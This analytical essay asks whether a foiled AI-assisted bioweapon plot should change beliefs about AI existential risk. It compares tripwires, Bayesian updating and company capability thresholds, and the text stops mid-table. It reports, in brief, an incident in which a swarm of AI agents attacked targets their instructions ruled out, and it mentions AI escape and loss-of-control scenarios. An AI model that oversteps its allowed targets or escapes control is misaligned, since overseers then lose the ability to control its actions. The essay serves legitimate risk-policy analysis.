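# Bioweapon close calls as a test of whether AI is an existential risk, and how to fix such thresholds in advance

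## What it means to fix a threshold before the event

Experts disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, notes that some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Honigsbaum's *Regulate or die!* (2026) reports expert estimates of the probability ranging from 1 to 50 per cent. Some of the doubters say that a concrete event would change their minds, and they tend to name a biological attack planned with the help of AI that the authorities stop just in time. Saying so beforehand fixes a threshold, though how much that settles depends on exactly what the doubter has fixed.

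An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk* is somewhat wider and includes any "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would qualify. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe, but it does not qualify because humanity recovered. COVID-19 does not qualify either, because humanity is recovering from it, though it caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

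A close call, or near miss, is an event that could have led to mass harm but failed or was stopped before it did. Two airliners that pass within metres of each other and land safely have had a close call.

An event is a warning shot if it shows people a larger danger still to come, whether or not the event itself does any harm. A small earthquake that persuades a town to strengthen its buildings is a warning shot. In 2026, the AI company OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that their instructions had ruled out. This was a warning shot for at least one person. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had read the arguments for years and found them intellectually convincing, but stayed sceptical "deep down" until that incident.

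Papers define "warning shot" differently, which affects which events count. *Preparing for a warning shot* keeps the term for a public display of misalignment, meaning an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions. A foiled terrorist plot would not count under that definition, because the AI would have done what its user wanted. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot convincing if more than half of policy-makers then want to stop AI development. That threshold is clear, but it describes a reaction, so nobody can use it to tell which event to look out for.

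A threshold is a condition that someone states in advance, so that meeting it changes a belief or triggers an action. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proposed a threshold that would only change a belief, which was an AI system writing 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct.

A tripwire is a threshold paired in advance with a specific action. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, the physician Raj Panjabi (2026) describes one his team used in 2023, after the H5N1 bird flu virus infected a father in a remote Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. The team had already agreed that sustained transmission from person to person would make the news an emergency, and this would have meant committing billions of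 dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The team compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases, and advised waiting.

The emergency-room counts in that story were an indicator, an observation that people use to judge whether something has crossed a threshold. People in Washington couldn't see whether the virus was passing between villagers, but they could count patients.

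AI policy has its own terms for fixing a threshold in advance. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the capability alone a "tripwire" and the capability together with the response an "if-then commitment". In its example, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it.

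### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its systems, and Panjabi reports that it banned the accounts. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. The swarm of agents is a small instance of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase "loss of control scenario" for something much worse, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions for such a scenario: AI systems are capable of undermining human control, they have a propensity to do so, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity.

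The doubter's chosen event is a foiled biological plot, in which a human supplies the harmful intention. We could therefore learn a good deal from it about what AI systems can do, but very little about what they are inclined to do.

Biology is still the usual example because a contagious disease can keep spreading with no further effort from whoever started the outbreak. A small group could therefore in principle cause harm on a very large scale, whereas doubling the damage from a bomb takes something like a second bomb. Roughly half of human H5N1 cases are fatal, but the virus does not yet spread efficiently between people. Panjabi treats efficient spread as the line between two infected relatives in a village and a pandemic.

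### Event, belief and action

Someone who says a foiled attack would change their mind has chosen an event, but they usually haven't decided how far their belief should move or what anyone should do in response. These are separate decisions, and any of them can be left out.

The event needs a description clear enough that people with opposite views could agree afterwards on whether it happened. Some milestones meet this standard much better than others. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports what evidence participants said would considerably change their view. Coding ability came up eight times and the productivity of AI researchers three times, with one participant naming a tenfold gain. Another participant's milestone was the point at which "we can't understand how the model works at all". That point is hard to check, and some people would say it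 arrived years ago, whereas ten thousand lines of correct code would be fairly easy to check.

The word "considerably" leaves the size of a change in belief almost entirely open. Someone who moves from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent has raised their estimate tenfold and may still think the matter a distraction. Someone who moves from 1 per cent to 50 per cent will probably want to reorganise their life. Unless they write down a figure or a range, both can truthfully say that the event changed their mind.

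According to Panjabi, current policy on AI and biology doesn't specify what action to take when a threshold is crossed. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including the capability for biological attack. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but adds that nothing followed because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen when it did. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed that October, has a related gap because it leaves companies largely free to judge when a risk is serious enough to act on.

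People can also deliberately set their threshold for acting well below their threshold for being convinced. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4 had produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold. The company still released it under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that further testing would produce such evidence. A person can act on a possibility they think unlikely if the consequences of being wrong are serious.

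A threshold should be fixed before the event, even though the facts will be clearer afterwards, because people fit an event to what they already believed. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* illustrates this with the Cold War, when commanders several times came close to launching nuclear weapons. Some people conclude from these close calls that the world was lucky, while others conclude that the danger was overblown because no city was destroyed. The second group may then ask for a "real" warning shot, which moves the threshold.

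Agreeing on a threshold also answers the complaint that arguments for existential risk have no testable content. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces part of the disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to a dispute over evidence. Andreessen makes this complaint, while Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI system escapes. If the two had agreed on an event in advance, they would at least know what counted as a test.

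### Updating, and what follows when nothing happens

Probability theory can be used to state beforehand how strong a piece of evidence an observation would be. Suppose a householder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that mice have moved into the kitchen. This probability, assigned before looking, is the prior. Suppose also that mice leave visible droppings on 40 per cent of nights, and that in a kitchen without mice a crumb or speck of dirt is mistaken for droppings on 5 per cent of nights.

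In the morning there are droppings on the floor. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that observation is if there are mice than if there are none: 40 divided by 5, or 8. The rule for combining it with the prior is short when the prior takes the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the posterior, the probability after looking, is about 67 per cent.

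Fixing a change of belief in advance means choosing the numbers before seeing the evidence, as the householder can choose the 40 and the 5 before going downstairs. Someone who badly wants there to be no mice will be tempted, on seeing the floor, to decide that crumbs often look like droppings, say on 30 nights in 100 instead of 5. The ratio then falls from 8 to 1.3, and the discovery hardly changes the householder's belief. Experts do something similar. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts on how they revised their views when events surprised them. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that "foxes", who weigh many conflicting considerations, revised their views by about 59 per cent of the calculated amount, while "hedgehogs", who tend to reason from one big idea, managed 19 per cent. In some exercises the hedgehogs revised their views in the wrong direction.

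Now suppose the floor is clean. Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, defines an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative, and as evidence against it if it is less likely. A clean floor is 60 per cent likely if there are mice and 95 per cent likely if there are none, so the estimated probability of mice falls from 20 per cent to about 14. People reason this way without numbers too. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, describe someone who looks for their keys on a bookshelf, sees only books, and concludes that the keys are elsewhere.

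So if an event would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it. The general form, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E, is

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior. The householder has a 12 per cent chance of finding droppings and an 88 per cent chance of finding a clean floor, and 0.12 × 0.667 + 0.88 × 0.136 comes to 0.20, which was the prior. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes this as a small chance of strong evidence in one direction balancing a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The weak evidence adds up, so after seven clean mornings the chance of mice is down to about 1 per cent, if the nights are independent of one another.

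Breaking this rule can have ugly results. Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century Jesuit who heard the confessions of accused witches, noticed that accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, and took her staying as proof too, because the devil must have held her back. If fleeing is evidence of guilt, staying must be at least slight evidence of innocence.

Applied to AI, the rule means that a person whose estimate of existential risk would rise on news of a foiled AI-assisted attack has to lower it somewhat for each year without such news. It also means that someone who is nearly certain a foiled plot will come to light within two years should already have an estimate close to the one they would hold after the news.

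A year without a close call counts against the hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made one more likely. If mice left droppings on only 6 per cent of nights, against a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a clean floor would lower the householder's estimate of the chance of mice from 20 per cent to 19.8, and droppings would raise it only to 23. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect no warning shots from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If they are right, years without a close call are little comfort, and a foiled plot would add little support for their view.

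Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even when they had no great expectation of finding any. Brewer argues that these appeals are warranted because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. For a biological close call, the fairly obvious related hypotheses are that somebody was looking and that they would have made a foiled plot public.

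### Three positions

Governments and companies have to choose whether to make rules early or late. Early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, and late ones may leave people unprotected from serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. Three positions on the bioweapon threshold have formed around this choice.

- People who would wait hold that arguments alone are too weak a basis for a high estimate of existential risk, and that a concrete event, such as a narrowly averted AI-assisted attack, is the right thing to raise it.
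- People who would draw the line at capabilities, Karnofsky among them, hold that what an AI system is able to do should set off precautions before anyone has attempted an attack.
- People who reject reliance on a close call, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* does, hold that it may never come, may come too late, or may lead the public to worry about terrorists with AI when the existential danger lies in AI that nobody controls.

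## The case for waiting for a concrete event

Someone who wants to see a foiled attack before counting AI among the existential risks can give reasons for waiting. Different writers supply different parts of the case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Arguments that AI will end humanity depend on many untested steps, and nobody has a reliable way to put a probability on the result.
2. Acting on a false alarm costs people the benefits of a technology and makes the next warning harder to believe.
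3. A close call would be a public fact, and much harder to explain away than an argument.
4. Biology is where AI could plausibly first help someone kill a very large number of people.

### Why a long argument does not settle it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed criticism of existing estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate to someone who doubts it. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from those to large ones. No comparable model exists for how AI technology and its governance will develop. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, which Narayanan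 and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Those judgements vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave figures very close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

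Some of the spread in estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose extinction requires five steps in sequence. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 33 per cent. Someone who gives each 50 per cent arrives at about 3 per cent, so a moderate disagreement about each step becomes a tenfold disagreement about the outcome. If an event then confirmed one of the steps, their estimates would rise to about 41 and 6 per cent, still more than a sixfold difference.

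A good record on other questions doesn't tell us which forecasters to trust on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million predictions to show with confidence that the other forecaster is better. A forecaster could therefore report one-in-a-million risks as one-in-a-hundred risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

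Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics forecasting extinction, but they hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Those who want restrictions therefore bear the burden of evidence.

One reader replied beneath the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reply seems right, and it is also a problem for sceptics who want to wait. If an estimate of 10 per cent has no foundation, neither does an estimate of 0.1 per cent. The argument supports giving no firm number rather than a low one. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes "not convinced" as "null hypothesis football", because each side treats its own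 view as the default and asks the other to disprove it.

### What a false alarm costs

Governments have restricted technologies because of harms they expected, and some of those restrictions look bad in hindsight. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the example of encryption software. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so it imposed export controls, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

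Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for a stronger justification when a government acts on "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", particularly if the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. They also doubt that restrictions on AI would achieve much, because models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In biology this includes closer checks on dangerous materials, which help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

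False alarms can also make later warnings less credible. In Liron Shapira's interview *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (2026), the economist and blogger Noah Smith said that when he talks to people in Washington about AI, they first ask whether he is with "the Yudkowsky people". He believes that years of warnings about superintelligence have made officials harder to convince of any AI danger. Shapira answered that some officials do support those warnings. Both were speaking from impressions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

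### Why a foiled biological attack

The best argument for expecting a close call to matter is Smith's view that people don't really understand a big danger until a small version of it happens. Before Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, US authorities did not watch bulk purchases of fertiliser, although the danger was easy to work out. People had warned the government for years that someone might fly planes into buildings, and little changed until September 11, 2001.

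These examples concern what makes institutions act, which can differ from what should change a belief. People can conclude more from an event than the evidence supports. Smith says the September 11 attacks made people worry about nuclear terrorism, though the attackers had no nuclear weapons. Public alarm can also follow an event that provides almost no new evidence. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and the news dominated politics for days. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Smith admits not knowing why, since other researchers had resigned with similar warnings for years.

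Smith considers a virus the likeliest way for AI to help kill most of humanity, with an army of robots "a distant second". He doubts that today's nuclear arsenals could bring down civilisation. His *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) also quotes a 2022 loss-of-control scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI system acting on its own goals works through a biological laboratory. A foiled plot would therefore test whether AI can give someone dangerous biological abilities they would otherwise lack, a step that some misuse and loss-of-control scenarios share. The answer may differ from person to person. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most, because a typical lone attacker has no particular expertise.

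Narayanan and Kapoor supply much of the case for waiting, but a foiled bioweapon plot might not change their minds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call the risk of bioweapons real but say it is no more an AI risk than "an internet risk", since information about such weapons is already widely available online. They would probably take a foiled plot as a reason to strengthen defences against bioterrorism in general.

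Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction mostly concern loss of control, which they call a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further observation could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly misaligned AI system to fail in some minor job long before anyone trusts it with an important one. This expectation would be tested if an AI system behaved well in minor jobs and then did serious harm in an important one, with no malicious user involved. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the reasoning behind the expectation, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it.

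### Who gathers the evidence

People can ask for evidence without asking policymakers to wait. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, call for policy that rests on evidence and warn that this is far from inevitable because policymaking is messy. Narayanan is one of the twenty authors, but people with quite different estimates of extinction risk could agree with that much. In practice, though, calls for "evidence-based policy" often imply that policy should leave catastrophic risks alone until we learn more. Transformer's 2024 article on the phrase observed that many of the people using it were sceptical of such risks and had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

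Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. Researchers have to look for evidence about AI, and Casper and colleagues argue that systematic biases shape what the AI community produces. If a government refuses to regulate until it has evidence, and nobody has to collect or disclose that evidence, the refusal can last indefinitely. They conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and deliberate about risks.

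This is a good reply to someone who would do nothing until a plot is discovered. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to fund research on risks, require reports of harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers. They complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people actually use AI. They also want policymakers to tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful, and to be ready to change policy if AI develops differently than they expect. That is a step towards agreeing on a threshold in advance, although they don't specify which finding should lead to which policy.

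Waiting also requires a view about how much time is left, and such views can go out of date quickly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) called the risk real but remote, and advised policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent harms. It argued partly that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, Smith wrote that AI had solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics. The advice to put urgent harms first may still be defensible, but those reasons no longer support it.

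### Noah Smith's change of mind

Smith's own estimate rose about tenfold without a close call. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he argued that chatbots had "no plausible mechanism" for ending humanity. He granted that a terrorist might learn something from one, but said a determined search of the literature would turn up the same information. He also expected a dangerous chatbot to cause smaller harms first, which would alert people. In December 2025, *My thoughts on AI safety* explained why he still did not much fear superintelligence. Around that time he put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and he later said he would then have put the chance of civilisation collapsing at perhaps 1 per cent.

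By early 2026 Smith put the chance of extinction or collapse at roughly 10 per cent. He declined to say how often humanity would recover from a collapse, so his estimate of existential risk in the strict sense is lower by an unknown amount. His view of superintelligence had hardly changed, and nearly all of the increase came from the possibility that a person would use AI agents to cause a catastrophic pandemic.

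Smith changed his mind in large part because AI had gained capabilities he had not foreseen. Language models could write and run software on their own, and agents could work for long periods while following a human's instructions. He had expected very powerful AI to develop a will of its own, like a god, but now thought it might first resemble a genie, which carries out whatever its owner wishes. When Shapira asked what he would have said a year earlier, Smith at first answered "probably about ten percent", which suggested that nothing had changed. He then explained that an accurate description of the new agents would have changed his mind at the time.

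The rest came from considering a different argument. Smith said he had been so busy rejecting Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios that he had neglected more likely ones. He already knew that people can be malicious and that viruses can kill on a vast scale, but he had not connected those facts with obedient, capable AI agents.

The evidence supports the direction of this change better than its size. Smith questioned several AI models about the risk, and by his own account their estimates began at about 1.5 per cent and reached 10 per cent only after he had "badgered" them. He also looked at a survey in which AI forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10 per cent, and decided that people should at least act as if the 10 per cent group were right.

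Incidents in which AI agents disobey their users lower Smith's estimate of the risk, because a disobedient agent is less useful to a malicious person and its failures give society a warning before something worse happens. Alarming incidents therefore don't always raise a sceptic's estimate.

Since then he has grown impatient with waiting. In *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026) he gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10 per cent chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30 per cent chance of causing "world-changing" destruction. He also rejected the common argument that such an attack must be harder than it looks because nobody has carried one out yet. This is compatible with his belief that institutions act only after a small disaster, because he is describing their behaviour, not recommending it.

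Some biologists think Smith has the risk badly wrong. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes a rebuttal by Claus Wilke, who develops and evaluates AI systems for protein design and has far more experience in the subject than Smith. In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) answer that experts keep underestimating AI in their own fields. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it did so within weeks. In biology, the median expert in one forecasting study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2030, but it had already done so by April 2025. These are good reasons to distrust an expert's confidence about what AI cannot do, but they are weaker evidence about an actual attack, which takes more than answering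 questions correctly.

Smith and Naam call it "a very foolish attitude" to disbelieve that AI can kill us until it does. That is a fair criticism of anyone who insists on a completed catastrophe, but someone who would accept a foiled plot as evidence is asking for much less.

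## The case for drawing the line at capabilities

Even a foiled plot is a late warning, because by the time the police stop someone who is planning a biological attack with AI, an AI system is already capable of helping, somebody has decided to use it, and the plan has gone far enough to attract attention. People who favour a capability threshold would act at the first of these stages. They would test what a system can do, preferably before its developer releases it, and take the precautions if the result is bad.

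Drawing the line at capabilities would be too cautious for some kinds of harm, such as fraud, which Karnofsky mentions. If AI made fraud much easier, the first cases would cost banks money, the banks would spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and most of the potential damage might never happen. Waiting for incidents is reasonable when the early ones are small and the defence can catch up, but it is a much worse policy for a contagious disease, because the first successful attack might be the catastrophe.

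Precautions also take time to prepare. OpenAI published its first capability thresholds in December 2023, well before its models came near them, so that it could plan what to do as those capabilities emerged.

### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes six tripwires, which he chose using five criteria. The first is a plausible account of how the capability would add to the risks that society already faces. The second is that the necessary precautions might be difficult. If a quick and cheap measure would remove most of the danger, developers should take it as soon as the danger seems even somewhat plausible, so they don't need a tripwire. His difficult precautions include making sure that users cannot get forbidden help from a model and stopping thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

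The third criterion is very large damage. Karnofsky looked for threats with a non-trivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing it more than $10 billion. He also wanted each description to be specific enough to guide test design, and he considered only capabilities that might arrive fairly soon.

People can use Karnofsky's dollar figures to judge when precautions are worth their cost, but the tripwires won't settle the argument about existential risk. A $100 billion disaster would be much smaller than COVID-19, which cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output and was not an existential catastrophe. A person could accept all six tripwires and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent.

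A model crosses his first biological tripwire if it can advise a person without deep expertise as effectively as a human expert could, so that the person's attempt to produce and release a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon would have "a substantial chance of succeeding". The person is assumed to have a college education and a moderate amount of time and money. At present few people have the necessary expertise, and very few of those want to use it this way. A model that could stand in for the expert would remove the shortage of expertise.

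A model crosses a second tripwire if it could raise several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts had reached by 2023.

Karnofsky points out that the danger also depends on things other than AI, such as how strictly society controls the materials and equipment. The same model could therefore be over or under the line depending on how careful society is.

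He calls the whole list a sketch and admits that he hasn't done the detailed cost-benefit analysis it needs. He argues that AI companies do not wait for such an analysis before they build stronger systems, so they should not wait for one before committing to precautions. This seems right about voluntary commitments by companies, but it does less to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to states restricting people's freedom because of harms nobody has demonstrated.

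### Limit evals and cheaper tests

In the ideal experiment for the first tripwire, researchers would recruit determined people without relevant expertise, give half of them the AI model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group managed to produce and release a weapon. The difference between the groups would be the model's uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. Nobody can run this experiment because it would mean letting people release real weapons.

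Karnofsky's substitute is a "limit eval" (short for evaluation), the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In his example, a model has to guide an amateur all the way through a task that is safe but as difficult as the dangerous one. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had recently finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to find out how easily another country might do it.

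Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use cheaper ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses for exploratory purposes. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet made public. The model reads about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This needs no volunteers or new laboratory work, but predicting results is very different from guiding an amateur through a difficult task.

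A quick test is still useful if any model that could pass the limit eval would also pass the quick test. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability would pass the quick test 98 per cent of the time, a model without it would pass 30 per cent of the time, and the developer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the capability. If the model fails, that probability falls to about 0.3 per cent, which is very reassuring. If it passes, the probability rises to about 27 per cent, and the developer needs a harder test.

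Now suppose that models have improved across the board, so that even one without the dangerous capability passes 95 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the estimated probability that a model has the capability only from 10 per cent to 10.3 per cent, which makes the test almost worthless. Karnofsky expected this to happen to the easy tests of 2024, and he wanted people to describe the limit evals before they needed them.

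Developers have since come to rely on tests that take a lot of human labour. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgment about one of its 2026 models, highlights how much that judgment depended on such tests. The newest automated test it found for the more serious of Anthropic's two biological thresholds dated from May 2026.

A model might pass even the limit eval and still lack the capability, since helping someone in a controlled setting is easier than helping them in the world. But the developer would have no practical test left to show this. Karnofsky advises developers in that position to assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous and take the precautions.

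### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background. This threshold is close to Karnofsky's first tripwire.

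The higher threshold covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, or with only the best AI of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon's potential consequences would have to be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

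OpenAI's levels are called High and Critical. The High level covers models that enable novices to create biological or chemical threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from 2025, objects that it is unclear whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. This gap is serious because the number of people who could do harm differs by a factor of ten thousand between the two readings.

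Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold by the amount of harm instead. A model reaches the "critical capability level" if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The category also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. A lower "tracked" level, new in this version, covers a material risk of attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

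A threshold based on expected harm concerns what people care about, but someone has to estimate that harm, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls such estimates "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Narayanan and Kapoor find much the same difficulty in estimates of extinction risk, although extinction is a greater harm and involves a longer chain of events.

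All three companies attach a response to their thresholds. Anthropic promises automated filters, vetted access for users who need an exemption, and security against theft once a model crosses its lower threshold. At the higher threshold, it extends protections at least as strong to more uses of the model and shares advice on early detection with policymakers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a High model, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

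Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at the critical level. It also sets an earlier "alert threshold", meant to flag models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This is sensible because capabilities can grow between tests. However, the company may count a release as less risky if other developers already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. What happens when a model crosses the line therefore depends partly on what competitors have done.

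### Which models have crossed

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their leading models as above the lower line but below the higher one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report released with it in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher line.

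Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall short of the higher line, CB-2. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short too, again with some uncertainty.

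Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Nobody seems to doubt that it is over the lower line, as its weaker predecessors were. The evidence was mixed. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce certain reports without the model's help, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in capability before it mattered.

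Mowshowitz's question is about the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 is quite precise about the team, the budget and the weapon, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. People can therefore agree on the definition, see all the results, and still disagree about whether a model meets it.

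Anthropic has dealt with some of this uncertainty by acting early. It released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 at launch, although it did not think that CB-2 had been reached. This hindered biologists with ordinary questions. Anthropic took a similar approach with the 5.2 models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are a single underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

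EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capabilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra independently before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology.

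### Panjabi's triggers

These thresholds govern what a company does with its own models. Panjabi wants the government to have triggers too, modelled on the one his team used for H5N1 bird flu in 2023. That trigger was sustained spread between people, and he says it kept the team from dismissing a real emergency and from escalating a false one. The second benefit should appeal to people who worry about false alarms.

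Gates's warning that AI had crossed the threshold for biological attack had no such agreement behind it. The threshold that worried him most was an AI's ability to design a weapon that could kill millions. It isn't clear how this fits with the companies' own judgments. Anthropic and OpenAI agree that their models have crossed the threshold if Gates meant help with known weapons, but Anthropic says its models have not if he meant the design of new ones. Panjabi's complaint that no response followed holds in either case.

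Panjabi is more concerned with the step after design. A model that can write a research plan cannot carry it out, because the work still needs physical materials, equipment and a laboratory. His three triggers are all signs that this barrier is weakening.

| What Panjabi is watching for | The action he pairs with it |
|---|---|
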